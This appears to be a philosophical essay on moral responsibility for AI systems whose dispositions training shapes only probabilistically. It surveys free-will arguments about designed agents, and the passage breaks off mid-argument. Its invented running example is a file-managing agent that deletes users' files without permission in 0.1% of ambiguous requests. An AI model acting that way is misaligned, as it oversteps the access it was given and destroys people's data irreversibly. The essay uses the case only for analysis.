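# Moral responsibility for an AI system's choices when its developers shape its dispositions only probabilistically

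## How training shapes an AI system's behaviour, and what responsibility requires

Developers shape an AI system's behaviour mostly by training it rather than by writing rules, and training makes some kinds of behaviour likely and others rare without making any of them certain. When such a system causes harm, it is often unclear who is morally responsible, in the sense of being properly open to blame. The question belongs partly to the philosophy of free will, which has a long-running debate about agents whose characters someone else has formed, and partly to the ethics of technology, which includes a debate about machines whose makers cannot fully predict their behaviour.

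A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. For an AI system, it can be stated as a probability. Probabilistic shaping means changing how likely an agent is to act in some way without fixing what it does on any one occasion. The developer is the organisation that trains and releases the system, the deployer builds it into a product, and the user gives it work.

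### From training data to a tendency

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. The computation depends on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts the weights in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, gives a typical order: pretraining on a very large body of text, more training of the same general kind, fine-tuning on examples, tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning.

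In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in mostly human-written text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a general predictor of text. Fine-tuning on examples uses the same objective on a narrower set of material, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as prompts paired with suitable responses. A developer who wants a system to ask before it deletes anything can supply thousands of examples in which the response asks first. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses, one marked as better, and shifts probability towards the better one.

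Reinforcement learning works differently, because the model produces its own training material. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), on the energy used to build the Olmo 3 models, describes how one program, the generator, runs the model to produce attempts at a task, and another, the trainer, uses those attempts to update the weights. A scoring rule rates each attempt, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This stage therefore depends on sampling, so Keshet's claim in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) that sampling plays no part in training holds for pretraining but not for reinforcement learning.

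The Olmo team also dropped prompts on which the model already succeeded too often, since it had little left to learn from them. Presumably something similar happens with bad behaviour. A trainer has far fewer chances to penalise a fault that turns up in one attempt in a thousand than one that turns up in one attempt in twenty, so the last remnant of a tendency may be the hardest part to train away.

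### Sampling at the time of use

After training the weights stay put, and the model goes to work one token at a time. At each step it computes a raw score $z$ for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting chosen when the model runs. The lower the temperature, the more probability is concentrated on the top-scoring token.

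*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. The raw scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which sum to 19.125. Dividing each by the total gives the probabilities in the middle row of the table below.

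| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

To sample a token, the software lays these probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains the number. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.50 leads the agent to look up the order, while a draw of 0.99 leads it to deny the request. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new scores, and the process repeats.

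Training changes the scores. Suppose a developer wants fewer denials and trains the toy agent until the score for denying drops from −1.0 to −4.0. At temperature 1, the probability of a denial falls from 1.9% to about 0.1%. No finite score would make it zero, because an exponential is always positive. The people running the model can make it zero by having the software always take the top-scoring token, or discard all but the few most probable tokens before the draw. But these methods only remove tokens that rank low at that step, so they don't stop an unwanted token in a context where it ranks high.

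When a chatbot produces a different token, often only the wording changes. An agent, meaning a system that uses tools and acts on the results, turns its text into commands. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a command to look up an order differs by only a few tokens from a command to escalate a dispute, and that the two runs then diverge because the agent gets different information back and bases its next step on it.

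### An invented example: the deleted files

The following case and its figures are invented. A developer releases an agent that manages people's files. Some requests are ambiguous, such as when a user asks it to free up disk space without saying which files it can delete. Early versions of the agent deleted files without permission in 5% of these requests, and training cut the rate to 0.1%. Users make 2 million such requests a year, so the expected number of unauthorised deletions is about 2,000 a year, down from 100,000 at the earlier rate. One of the 2,000 destroys the only copy of a bookkeeper's accounts.

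The case raises two questions. Did the developer control that deletion, or indeed any single one of them? And who answers for it?

The yearly total is much easier to predict than any single deletion. If the deletions are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the total is $\sqrt{2{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.999}$, or about 45. The total will then very probably be between 1,900 and 2,100, but nobody can tell in January whether the bookkeeper's accounts will be among those deleted.

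Two different kinds of agent could also have the same 0.1% deletion rate in a large test. One might carry a one-in-a-thousand risk on every request. The other might carry almost no risk on 999 requests in every thousand, but delete files nearly every time on the remaining one because of some oddity in its wording or in the folder. If the bookkeeper used the first agent, she lost her files by chance, whereas with the second, something about her request or folder made the deletion nearly certain.

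### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty about a single deletion enters in three places: the training run, the sampling of tokens, and the situation that the agent meets.

A training run includes random choices, such as the order in which the data arrive, and these can affect how the model behaves. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning models five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that starts off the computer's random choices, and then measuring how readily each model went along with harmful requests. The widest gap was in a small model with about a billion weights, whose harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. That gap may not carry over to large models. Still, a developer who repeated the training in the file case might well have ended up with a rate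 somewhat above or below 0.1%. This uncertainty matters mostly before release, since the developer can test the model once it is finished.

Which tokens a model will produce remains uncertain each time it is used. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether models consistently refuse or comply when the same prompt is repeated. The decision changed on 19.4% of prompts at temperature 1 and on 7.8% at temperature 0, even though the software is supposed to choose the top-scoring token every time at that setting.

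Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) offers an explanation of how output can vary at temperature 0. The company's engineers sent a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that temperature and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The cause was the load on the server. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the group changes the order in which the machine adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference is enough to change which one the model picks. After the engineers rewrote the routines so that group size made no difference, all 1,000 responses were the same. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding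 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, also trace differences between runs to numerical effects, which can persist even with a fixed seed.

The last source of uncertainty is the environment in which the system is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that people often use technologies in ways their designers did not foresee. An AI agent also encounters web pages that have changed since yesterday, databases that fail to respond, and folders that no tester thought of. Developers can use the probabilities a model computes when its outputs are sampled, but nobody has a probability for situations that no one has thought of.

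An event is a matter of objective chance if the complete state of the world beforehand, together with the laws of nature, leaves open whether it will happen. If those facts settle it and somebody merely lacks them, the probability measures that person's ignorance. By this test, the probabilities in sampling normally measure ignorance. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the "random" numbers usually come from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic procedure that yields the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Anyone who matches the weights, text, settings, numerical conditions and generator state will therefore get the same output. The same is true in principle of a training run and its seeds. If an engineer took a seed from physical noise, whether the result was a matter of objective chance would depend on whether the noise was. Server load, which looks random to a user, consists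 of other people's requests. Facts about software can't settle whether those requests, or unforeseen situations generally, involve objective chance, because that depends on whether human decisions and the physical world do. Either way, the developer doesn't know them in advance.

None of this would have helped the bookkeeper. Investigators can replay a run afterwards if someone logged everything it depended on, but that does not mean anyone could have predicted it.

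### What responsibility requires

Causing something is different from being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the case of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but they may well not be to blame for it. In the file case, the training that brought the rate down to 0.1% made such losses fifty times rarer. The developer contributed to the bookkeeper's loss by deciding to release an agent that still had this rate.

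Philosophers usually hold that people are morally responsible only for what was, in the relevant sense, under their control (the control condition) and what they foresaw or should have foreseen (the epistemic condition). If a machine causes harm and nobody meets both conditions, there is what the philosopher Andreas Matthias named a responsibility gap.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the second condition with an example. John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. It seems that John is to blame only if he was aware of what he was doing, why it was wrong and what might follow, and perhaps also that he could have done something else. If he mistook the button for a light switch, he has an excuse, unless the mistake was his fault, for example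 because he ignored a warning sign above the button.

Philosophers disagree about how specific John's foresight has to be. Some hold that he must have believed that an event of just this kind might result. Others require only that he believed someone might get hurt. The developer in the file case knows that deletions will happen, roughly how many, why they are bad, and that it could have held the agent back. It doesn't know whose files will be deleted, or when. On the looser view, that hardly matters. On the stricter view, the question is whether "some user's files" is specific enough, and it seems odd to excuse the developer for not knowing which users would be harmed when it knew roughly how many would be.

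The example makes this easy because the developer has measured the rate. It would be harder if the developer had never tested for deletions. Michael Zimmerman and some other philosophers think ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier act or omission that the person knew at the time was wrong. On this view, someone at the developer would have had to realise that it ought to test, and skip the test anyway. Their opponents think ignorance can also be blameworthy if the person was able to become aware and failed to.

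Control is harder to establish. The developer had control if that requires only some influence over the outcome and the ability to have prevented it, since the deletion would not have happened without a release. But if control requires settling what happens on the occasion itself, the developer had none, because nobody there was doing anything about the accounts when the agent deleted them, and nothing they had done earlier was aimed at that result. Most philosophers treat control and knowledge as separate requirements, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* records that some treat knowledge as part of control. On their view, measuring the rate would itself add to the developer's control.

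"Responsible" also covers more than one relation. Gary Watson separated attributability from accountability. An action is attributable to an agent if it expresses the agent's own values and so is evidence of what the agent is like. An agent is accountable if others may fairly make demands of it and hold its failures against it. Accountability requires more than attributability. We might, for instance, blame someone less because of a terrible upbringing, even though their actions are still plainly their own. David Shoemaker added answerability, which he connects with the judgments behind an action, though other philosophers use the word differently. In the sense that matters most for the file case, a party is answerable if others can rightly ask it to explain and justify what happened, whether or not it is to blame. A developer could owe the bookkeeper an explanation even if it had done everything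 anyone could reasonably expect.

### The main positions on free will

Much of the argument about control borrows from an older dispute about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together make every event inevitable, including human choices. Peter van Inwagen argues in his Consequence Argument that if determinism is true, our actions follow from the laws of nature and events before our birth, and since neither is up to us, our actions are not up to us either.

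Compatibilism is the view that an agent can be free and responsible even if its actions are determined by earlier causes. An early version, from Hobbes and Hume, held that people are free when they act as they choose and nothing forces or prevents them. But people who have been brainwashed may also act as they choose. Philosophers develop this objection in manipulation arguments, which compare a determined agent with one whose action somebody secretly arranged. Libertarians, in a sense unrelated to politics, agree with van Inwagen that free action requires determinism to be false, and add that some of our actions are free. Whether an agent's randomness comes from objective chance or a pseudo-random generator therefore matters much more to libertarians than to most compatibilists.

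Sceptics about free will think that nobody has the kind of freedom needed to deserve blame, but they do not usually give up holding people to account. Derk Pereboom, who rejects blame based on desert, keeps practices that protect potential victims, repair relationships or help people become better. He could still want the developer to explain the lost accounts and bring the 0.1% down.

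## The view that being designed takes away an agent's freedom

Few philosophers think that getting values from parents and teachers makes a person unfree, but some ways of acquiring values do seem to take freedom away, and being designed may be one of them. *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä 2016) borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works on philosophy twelve hours a day, every day, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she values many other things more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. He can't persuade her, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, loves it, and approves of her new life whenever she thinks it over. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous, meaning that she governs herself, and that Beth is not, even though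 their minds are now alike in every relevant way and they differ only in how they acquired their values.

The dean destroyed the values Beth already had. Because of him, everything she now uses to judge her life, including the standards she would need to criticise it, also comes from people who wanted her to live that way. If the loss of her old values is all that matters, designed agents have no complaint, because an agent with no earlier values loses nothing when someone installs its first set. But a designed agent would be in Beth's new position from its first moment. Its maker's control would be more complete than the dean's, because the agent would have no old friends to notice a change and no former commitments that might resurface.

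### Control that the agent doesn't notice

Robert Kane, a libertarian about free will, called this kind of influence covert nonconstraining control. Constraining control works against what someone wants, as when criminals hold a bank employee's family hostage to make him reveal the combination to the vault. Nonconstraining control shapes the wants themselves, so the victim willingly does what the controller intended. The control is covert because the victim doesn't know about it.

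Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent Machines, Collectives, and Moral Responsibility*, explains why it matters whether someone limits an agent's choices from outside or by altering the agent's mind. Suppose X wants Z to suffer and secretly blocks every action by which Y would spare Z. Y can still choose between damaging Z's reputation and emptying Z's bank account, and may well be responsible for either, because Y may have wanted to harm Z anyway. Suppose instead that X alters Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of leaving Z alone. Y has as many options as in the first case, but the choice among them no longer seems to be Y's own.

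Kane's idea is a problem even for compatibilists who require more than Hobbes and Hume did, for example that an agent respond to reasons or endorse the desires it acts on, because a careful enough controller could install those features too.

### The zygote argument

Mele's zygote argument is an extreme case, in which the controller does all her work before the agent is born. *The Zygote Argument remixed* (Fischer 2011) quotes the story in full. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe, so she can work out what will become of any zygote (fertilised egg) she assembles. She puts one together, atom by atom, in a woman named Mary. It grows into Ernie, who thirty years later deliberates, judges that a certain act is best, and performs it, which brings about Diana's event.

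Ernie is not like Beth. Nobody has brainwashed him. He is mentally healthy, exercises self-control, reasons well and is properly informed. If he has any values that he could not give up, they play no part in what he does. Mele designed him to satisfy everything that a compatibilist could reasonably ask for. The argument then runs:

1. Because of how Diana made his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
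2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, the origin of Ernie's zygote does not differ significantly from that of any normal human zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

The second premise is plausible because the laws of nature and the state of Diana's universe before an ordinary child's conception already settle what that child will do at thirty, even if nobody has calculated it. Fischer accepts this premise but rejects the conclusion. Mele gives no argument for the first premise and relies on the reader's intuition that Ernie isn't responsible. He doesn't fully share that intuition, so he is agnostic about the first premise and therefore about the conclusion.

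The argument's conclusion is too broad to support the view that design in particular takes away freedom. If both premises are true, Ernie and everybody else in his universe are unfree, and Diana's role is only to illustrate determinism vividly. Anyone who thinks designed agents are a special case has to accept the first premise and reject the second, by finding something about Ernie's origin that takes away his freedom and is absent from ours. Philosophers call this a soft-line reply to the argument, whereas a hard-line reply rejects the first premise.

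### Pereboom's four cases

The free will sceptic Derk Pereboom tries to rule out the soft-line reply by moving from manipulation to ordinary life in small steps. De Marco and Cyr (2024) set out his four cases in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. In each, Professor Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons while meeting the usual compatibilist conditions.

- Case 1: Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states remotely. Just before he starts to reason about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that this will result in his decision to kill White. He would not have killed White otherwise.
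- Case 2: The neuroscientists do their work at the start of Plum's life, by programming him, and never touch him again.
- Case 3: Nobody programs Plum. He grows up in an egoistic society that gives him the same tendencies.
- Case 4: Plum acquires the same tendencies in an ordinary deterministic world with no manipulators in it.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters, so if Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, he isn't responsible in Case 4 either. According to Demetriou's *The Soft-line Solution*, Pereboom's explanation is that Plum lacks the necessary control because his manipulators causally determine his thoughts and behaviour. Case 4 has no manipulators, so for the explanation to apply there, it has to cover causes beyond Plum's control in general.

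Case 2 looks the most like training an AI system, but the programming determines that Plum will reason egoistically and decide to kill in the situation he is in. Pereboom writes that the programming makes Plum's reasoning "often but not always egoistic", which could almost describe a disposition produced by probabilistic shaping. The phrase describes how Plum reasons over his whole life, in which some situations bring out egoistic reasoning and others don't. Someone who knew everything about Plum and his circumstances could predict the murder with certainty.

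In the file case, the agent most like Plum is the one that is nearly certain to delete files when it meets an oddly worded request or an odd folder. But the neuroscientists programmed Plum so that he would make this decision, whereas the developer didn't know about the odd folder and was trying to eliminate deletions. So someone can accept Pereboom's verdict on Case 2 and still have no view about an agent whose maker only made a kind of act more or less likely. Pereboom wrote the case to test determinism, so he needed the decision to be determined.

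### Robots and the history of their values

Hakli and Mäkelä apply Mele's ideas to machines. They note that people who argue that robots aren't responsible tend to name a capacity that responsibility requires, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer, and say that robots lack it. Roboticists then promise to build that capacity into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä suppose that engineers succeed in making robots with consciousness, emotions, and the ability to reflect on their values and adopt the ones that reasons best support. They argue that these robots would still not be responsible, because engineers gave them those capacities, which makes their history more like Beth's than Ann's.

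On Mele's account of authentic values, a value is not authentically an agent's own if the agent is compelled to have it and did not arrange the compulsion. An agent is compelled in this sense if they cannot shed the value because their psychology prevents them from voluntarily taking any step towards weakening it. Mele allows that agents can be compelled from the start. If a devil created someone with certain values already fixed, those values would still be compelled, even though the devil would not have overridden any capacity for self-control, since there was none yet to override.

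A roboticist might object that modern robots learn, often in ways that surprise their makers. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that a robot needs some objective before it can learn anything, such as a reward function (a formula that scores outcomes). Without one, it would have no motive to do anything. The programmers choose this objective, the robot can't shed it, and it guides everything the robot learns. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast this with a soldier's son who takes on his father's values, becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing, and ends up a peace activist. They doubt that anyone could tell such a story about a robot.

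An obvious reply is that genes and upbringing programme people too. Hakli and Mäkelä agree, and say that autonomy is undermined by certain kinds of determination, not by determination as such. But they also say that compulsion needn't come from an agent, which makes it hard to count humans as autonomous. Nobody chose their own hunger or aversion to pain, and few people can get rid of either. If evolution can compel people as an engineer can compel a robot, much human conduct is rooted in compelled attitudes. Hakli and Mäkelä could point to the mercenary, who shows that people can outgrow many of the values they started with, but they had already granted that robots can also reflect on their values and adopt better ones.

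Dropping the requirement of an agent still has some appeal. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a gentle woman who goes to sleep during a strange electromagnetic storm and wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, which she does after deliberating about it. If Natalie isn't responsible, it can't be because somebody wanted her to kill, since nobody did. This would matter for AI systems, because many of their worst tendencies are ones that nobody wanted. The file agent's remaining tendency to delete things is more like what the storm caused than what the dean caused.

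The argument about reward functions fits some machines better than others. When developers use reinforcement learning on a language model, the scoring rule is part of the training program, so the released model has no reward function to maximise. It keeps the dispositions that the scores produced and can't shed them, because it can't adjust its own weights in use. Hakli and Mäkelä could say that these dispositions are the compelled attitudes. That works reasonably well for a strong tendency, such as asking before deleting, but "compelled" is an odd word for a tendency that appears once in a thousand requests.

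Hakli and Mäkelä extend the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). They argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either. This is a reply to some philosophers who had suggested that people and machines acting together form a hybrid agent, and that the machine could carry part of that agent's responsibility.

### Why companies are supposed to escape

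People design organizations as well as machines. Founders set a company's purpose, structure and first policies, and a university's charter may prevent it from ever mining gold. Yet most people are willing to blame a company that poisons a river. If being designed takes away an agent's freedom, that blame seems mistaken.

Courtenage tries to show that companies can be blamed while machines are excused. Designers make a thing to achieve some goal of theirs, so its design has to give them some assurance that it will. He argues that the design can do this only by shaping what the thing seeks and how it chooses. A machine is as unaware of its design as Beth is of the brainwashers, and its design is as much the source of its actions as the brainwashing is of hers. He concludes that design is a form of covert nonconstraining control and permanently excuses the machine.

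Courtenage argues that companies keep some freedom despite being designed, because a company's will depends on the wills of its members. Board members may care about the environment for reasons unrelated to the company's founding documents, and they can rewrite those documents to match. On his view, manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total, and in a company it is only partial. A machine may have a supervisor, an administrator and thousands of users, but none of them is part of it. Being able to rewrite its own code wouldn't free it, because it would judge every proposed change by standards that came from the original design. Courtenage doesn't think randomness would free it either, because designers put that in too, though he concedes that a very loose design might leave a machine room to be responsible.

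The claim that only total manipulation excuses an agent is a problem for Courtenage's conclusion about language models. Most of the text used to pretrain such a model was written by people who had never heard of the developer and had no plans for the model. Courtenage would presumably reply, correctly, that these writers are no more parts of the machine than its users are, but they aren't its designers either. A system that picked up many of its tendencies from millions of strangers is not obviously under anyone's total control, even if it isn't free.

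Any responsibility the machine loses need not pass to whoever designed it. It seems to in the thought experiments, where the dean, Diana and the neuroscientists all got exactly what they wanted. But the bookkeeper's developer trained against deletions, so if the developer is to blame for the lost files, it can't be for the reason that the neuroscientists are to blame for White's death.

### Designing willing servants

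Bartek Chomanski argued in 2019 that designers can wrong what they make without reducing its freedom. He considered machines that have human-level intelligence and whatever else personhood requires, and that are designed to have an overwhelming desire to serve human beings. He conceded that building these artificial persons might do more good than harm, and that they would be fully autonomous on some conceptions of autonomy. He still thought building them would be wrong because it would express the vice of manipulativeness.

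In *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?*, Musiał (2024) traces Chomanski's idea of manipulativeness as a vice to Marcia Baron, who drew on Aristotle. A manipulative person is too ready to arrange things so that others will act as he wants. The programmers of artificial servants do this by leaving the servants practically one choice of career and disregarding their ability to reason about it. Musiał points out that this shifts the debate from whether design harms the servants to the attitude of their designers. He also thinks the charge applies to many kinds of artificial person besides servants, and he looks for ways to make artificial persons that would avoid it.

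Chomanski's argument applies to probabilities more easily than Mele's or Pereboom's does. He considered artificial persons who would choose a life of service in only 80 cases out of 100, and his intuition was that making them would still be manipulative. He also asked about 60 and 51, and admitted that any threshold might be arbitrary. The charge of manipulation plausibly still holds at 80%, because it concerns how willing the designers are to steer somebody else's life, and they can be too willing without being certain of success.

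Chomanski allows that the servants might still be free. Bales (2024) makes the stronger claim in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. The two views have different consequences for blame. If Bales is right, the developer has interfered with the system's ability to govern itself. If only Chomanski is right, the developer may be at fault for how it shaped the system, but the system's choices remain its own.

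The charge of manipulativeness requires an agent with a rational life that its designer could disregard, and it is doubtful that a program for managing files has one. Musiał also follows Baron in allowing that manipulativeness can sometimes be justified, particularly to prevent serious harm. So even if the program did have a rational life, training it to ask before it deletes somebody's accounts would be easy to justify. Chomanski himself argues in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?* that the wrongness of building such servants is not a sufficient reason to make it a crime.

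### What people say about Ernie

The first premise of the zygote argument depends on a reaction to a story. In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova ran two online studies to check how many people have that reaction. Participants read about Bill, an ordinary, rational man who acts on his deeply held values after long deliberation on his thirtieth birthday. They rated, from −3 to 3, how far they agreed that he was morally responsible, that he deserved blame or praise, and that he deserved punishment or credit. Cova combined the answers into one score.

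The first study had 532 participants after Cova removed those who failed comprehension and attention checks. In one version, a goddess named Diane creates Bill's zygote knowing there is a 100% chance that he will kill his aunt for her money. In another, she knows only that there is a 98% chance that the zygote will become Bill and a 95% chance that he will kill. In a third, Bill's parents conceive him in the usual way. Other participants read versions in which Bill gives his inheritance to create a homeless shelter. The second study, with 1,111 participants, replaced these acts with keeping or returning a lost wallet containing $500, in case the murder was so shocking that people ignored everything else. It also lowered the uncertain goddess's estimate of the chance that Bill would act this way from 95% to 67%.

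| What Bill does | Diane creates him, certain of the act | Diane creates him, thinking the act likely | Diane does not create him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills his aunt | 1.90 | 2.23 | 2.73 |
| Creates a shelter | 1.66 | 1.87 | 1.82 |
| Keeps the wallet | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Returns the wallet | 1.82 | 1.80 | 1.99 |

All the averages were above zero. When Diane was certain, 88% of participants in the first study and 78% in the second scored on the responsible side of the scale. Most people therefore don't share the reaction that the first premise depends on.

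Design did make some difference to how people judged bad deeds. They held the murderous Bill less responsible if Diane had made him. The second study found no significant differences among its versions, but when Cova asked another 255 people about a Bill in a world without goddesses, they held him more responsible for keeping the wallet (1.25) than people had held the Bill Diane made (0.85). For good deeds, being designed made no significant difference to the score in either study. Cova thinks this is because people find it easier to believe that good acts come from someone's true self. When a designed man does something terrible, some of them suspect that it wasn't really him. This supports the soft-line reply, because the people who let Bill off seem to see him as different from an ordinary man, and the second premise denies that he is.

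Cova's further conclusion, that determinism has nothing to do with these reactions, seems too strong, because the evidence on whether a designer's certainty matters to people is mixed. Cova relies on the scores for a certain and an uncertain Diane, which did not differ significantly in either study. But in the first study, people were significantly less inclined to blame Bill for the murder when Diane was certain of it (1.74) than when she put the chance at 95% (2.28), and more inclined to think that he had no control. The difference in blame did not recur in the second study, even though that study compared certainty with a much lower chance, 67%.

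Mele doubts that the judgments of untrained people count for much here. He would rather ask people who have thought hard about free will and are still undecided about compatibilism. Cova answers that responsibility is not a technical notion to which experts have special access, and adds that he is an expert and has never had the intuition himself. A survey can't show that Ernie is responsible, but the first premise had little support except the expectation that readers would agree, and most of Cova's participants did not.

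## The view that a designed agent can be free and responsible

Most participants in Cova's studies held Bill responsible even when a goddess had created him knowing exactly what he would do. Several philosophers agree. They think responsibility depends on what an agent is like when it acts, for example whether it can weigh reasons and act on its own values. On this view, an agent with the right features is responsible whether it got them from nature, its parents or an engineer.

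This view of Ernie is the hard-line reply, which holds him responsible, while the soft-line reply excuses him. De Marco and Cyr point out that nobody has to take the same line on every case. Some philosophers excuse agents who were brainwashed but hold designed agents responsible. This distinction matters for AI systems because a developer can change a system both before and after deployment.

### Frankfurt and Watson

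Harry Frankfurt started from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette but also want not to act on that desire. If he smokes anyway, he acts on a desire he doesn't identify with. Another smoker may be content to act on the same desire. On Frankfurt's view, this second smoker acts freely and is responsible for what he does, regardless of where the desire came from or how he came to identify with it.

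Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, quotes Frankfurt, who saw no paradox in the idea that a manipulator might create a morally free agent. Frankfurt reasoned that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and sometimes change us radically, without excusing us. His view commits him to saying that Beth is as responsible for her new working life as Ann is for hers. The philosopher Michael McKenna calls that sort of claim jarring. It is less jarring when made about Ernie, because he never had other values to lose.

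Gary Watson reached a similar conclusion. He found it hard to see how it could matter to someone's freedom or control whether a designer or the natural world determines their actions. Compatibilists deny that being determined by nature takes away freedom, so if the two cases are alike, they have to accept that a designer could produce a free agent.

Watson also explained why this sounds wrong. Stories about programmers or goddesses give many details of the agent's origin but few of the agent itself. Once the missing details are filled in, the agent will either have the abilities that responsibility requires or lack one of them. If it lacks one, that lack excuses it, and the design only explains how the lack arose. This seems right about many machines. A robot that can't recognise a reason against its orders is not responsible for following them, and we can see that without knowing who built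 it. But Watson's argument assumes that a designer makes no more difference to responsibility than a natural cause does, which soft-line theorists dispute.

The hard line looks more natural when the intervention is smaller. Gudmunsen imagines altering one gene in a zygote so that the resulting person will resist cancer. If that person robs a bank at thirty, the alteration doesn't excuse the robbery. Gudmunsen doesn't count the alteration as design, because it explains hardly anything the person does. But the case shows that deliberate tampering before birth isn't enough to excuse someone, so anyone who thinks design excuses an agent has to say how much of the agent's conduct the maker's work must explain.

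### Fischer's split verdict

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that responsibility requires guidance control, which means acting from one's own, suitably reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism is the process that produces an action, such as ordinary deliberation. It is reasons-responsive if, roughly, it would have produced a different action had there been a good reason for one. Whether it is one's own depends on its history. Hypnosis or brainwashing could install a process that responds to reasons, but if it bypasses the person, Fischer thinks the process isn't theirs.

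Fischer's verdict on Professor Plum therefore depends on when the neuroscientists intervene. In Pereboom's Case 1, Plum is an adult with his own way of reasoning. The neuroscientists bypass it by pressing a button that makes him reason egoistically, so that reasoning isn't his and he isn't responsible for the murder. In Case 2, they programme him at the start of his life, when he has no earlier way of reasoning to bypass. Fischer sees no reason to deny that the mechanisms they gave him are his own, and so thinks Plum can be responsible in this case.

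Fischer also argues that Ernie is responsible, by changing the story a little at a time. In his first version, John and Mary's contraception fails, and they have a son, Ernie, who thirty years later does what Diana's Ernie does. Their universe is deterministic, and Ernie meets whatever conditions a compatibilist might set. His responsibility surely doesn't depend on the contraception. Fischer then supposes that the couple wanted a child, that they had detailed hopes for him, that they had sex at that precise moment because they believed it would make him act this way, and finally that they intended this result. He thinks none of these changes affects Ernie's responsibility, and that replacing the couple with Diana wouldn't either.

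In a second story, a random-number generator at a fertility clinic registers a 1, which causes a robot with no conscious states to implant a zygote in Mary while she sleeps. Fischer then changes the story so that Diana implants the zygote and has detailed plans for the child, Ernie. Everything else stays the same, including Ernie's life, and Fischer can't see why Diana's plans should excuse Ernie.

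These stories give good reason to think that a maker's intentions don't matter by themselves, but weaker reason to think that a maker's control doesn't matter. John and Mary's theory about timing is a superstition, and they would have acted on it whatever Ernie was going to do. Diana worked out what her zygote would become, and presumably she would have arranged the atoms differently if the result weren't what she wanted. Someone who excuses Ernie can say that Diana's control is the reason, and Fischer skips over this difference when one of his small changes replaces the couple with the goddess.

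If Fischer is right about intentions, the result applies to well-meaning makers too. The developer in the file case was trying to stop the deletions. That may affect how much blame the developer deserves, but it wouldn't change how responsible the agent is.

De Marco and Cyr mention that Fischer later suggested our reactions to manipulated agents are responses to their lack of autonomy, and he thinks agents can be responsible without autonomy. If he is right, designing willing servants could violate their autonomy, as Bales claims, and the servants could still be to blame when they do wrong.

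### McKenna and the burden of proof

McKenna's reply to Pereboom takes the four cases in the opposite order. Pereboom starts with the remote-controlled Plum of Case 1, whom most readers excuse, and works towards the ordinary Plum of Case 4. McKenna's argument, as De Marco and Cyr describe it, runs as follows:

1. Start with Case 4, in which Plum grows up in an ordinary deterministic world and nobody manipulates him. Someone with an open mind has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible.
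2. That person should therefore be undecided about him.
3. Pereboom says that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters. Suppose he is right.
4. Then the same person should be undecided about Case 3, and so about Case 2 and Case 1 as well.

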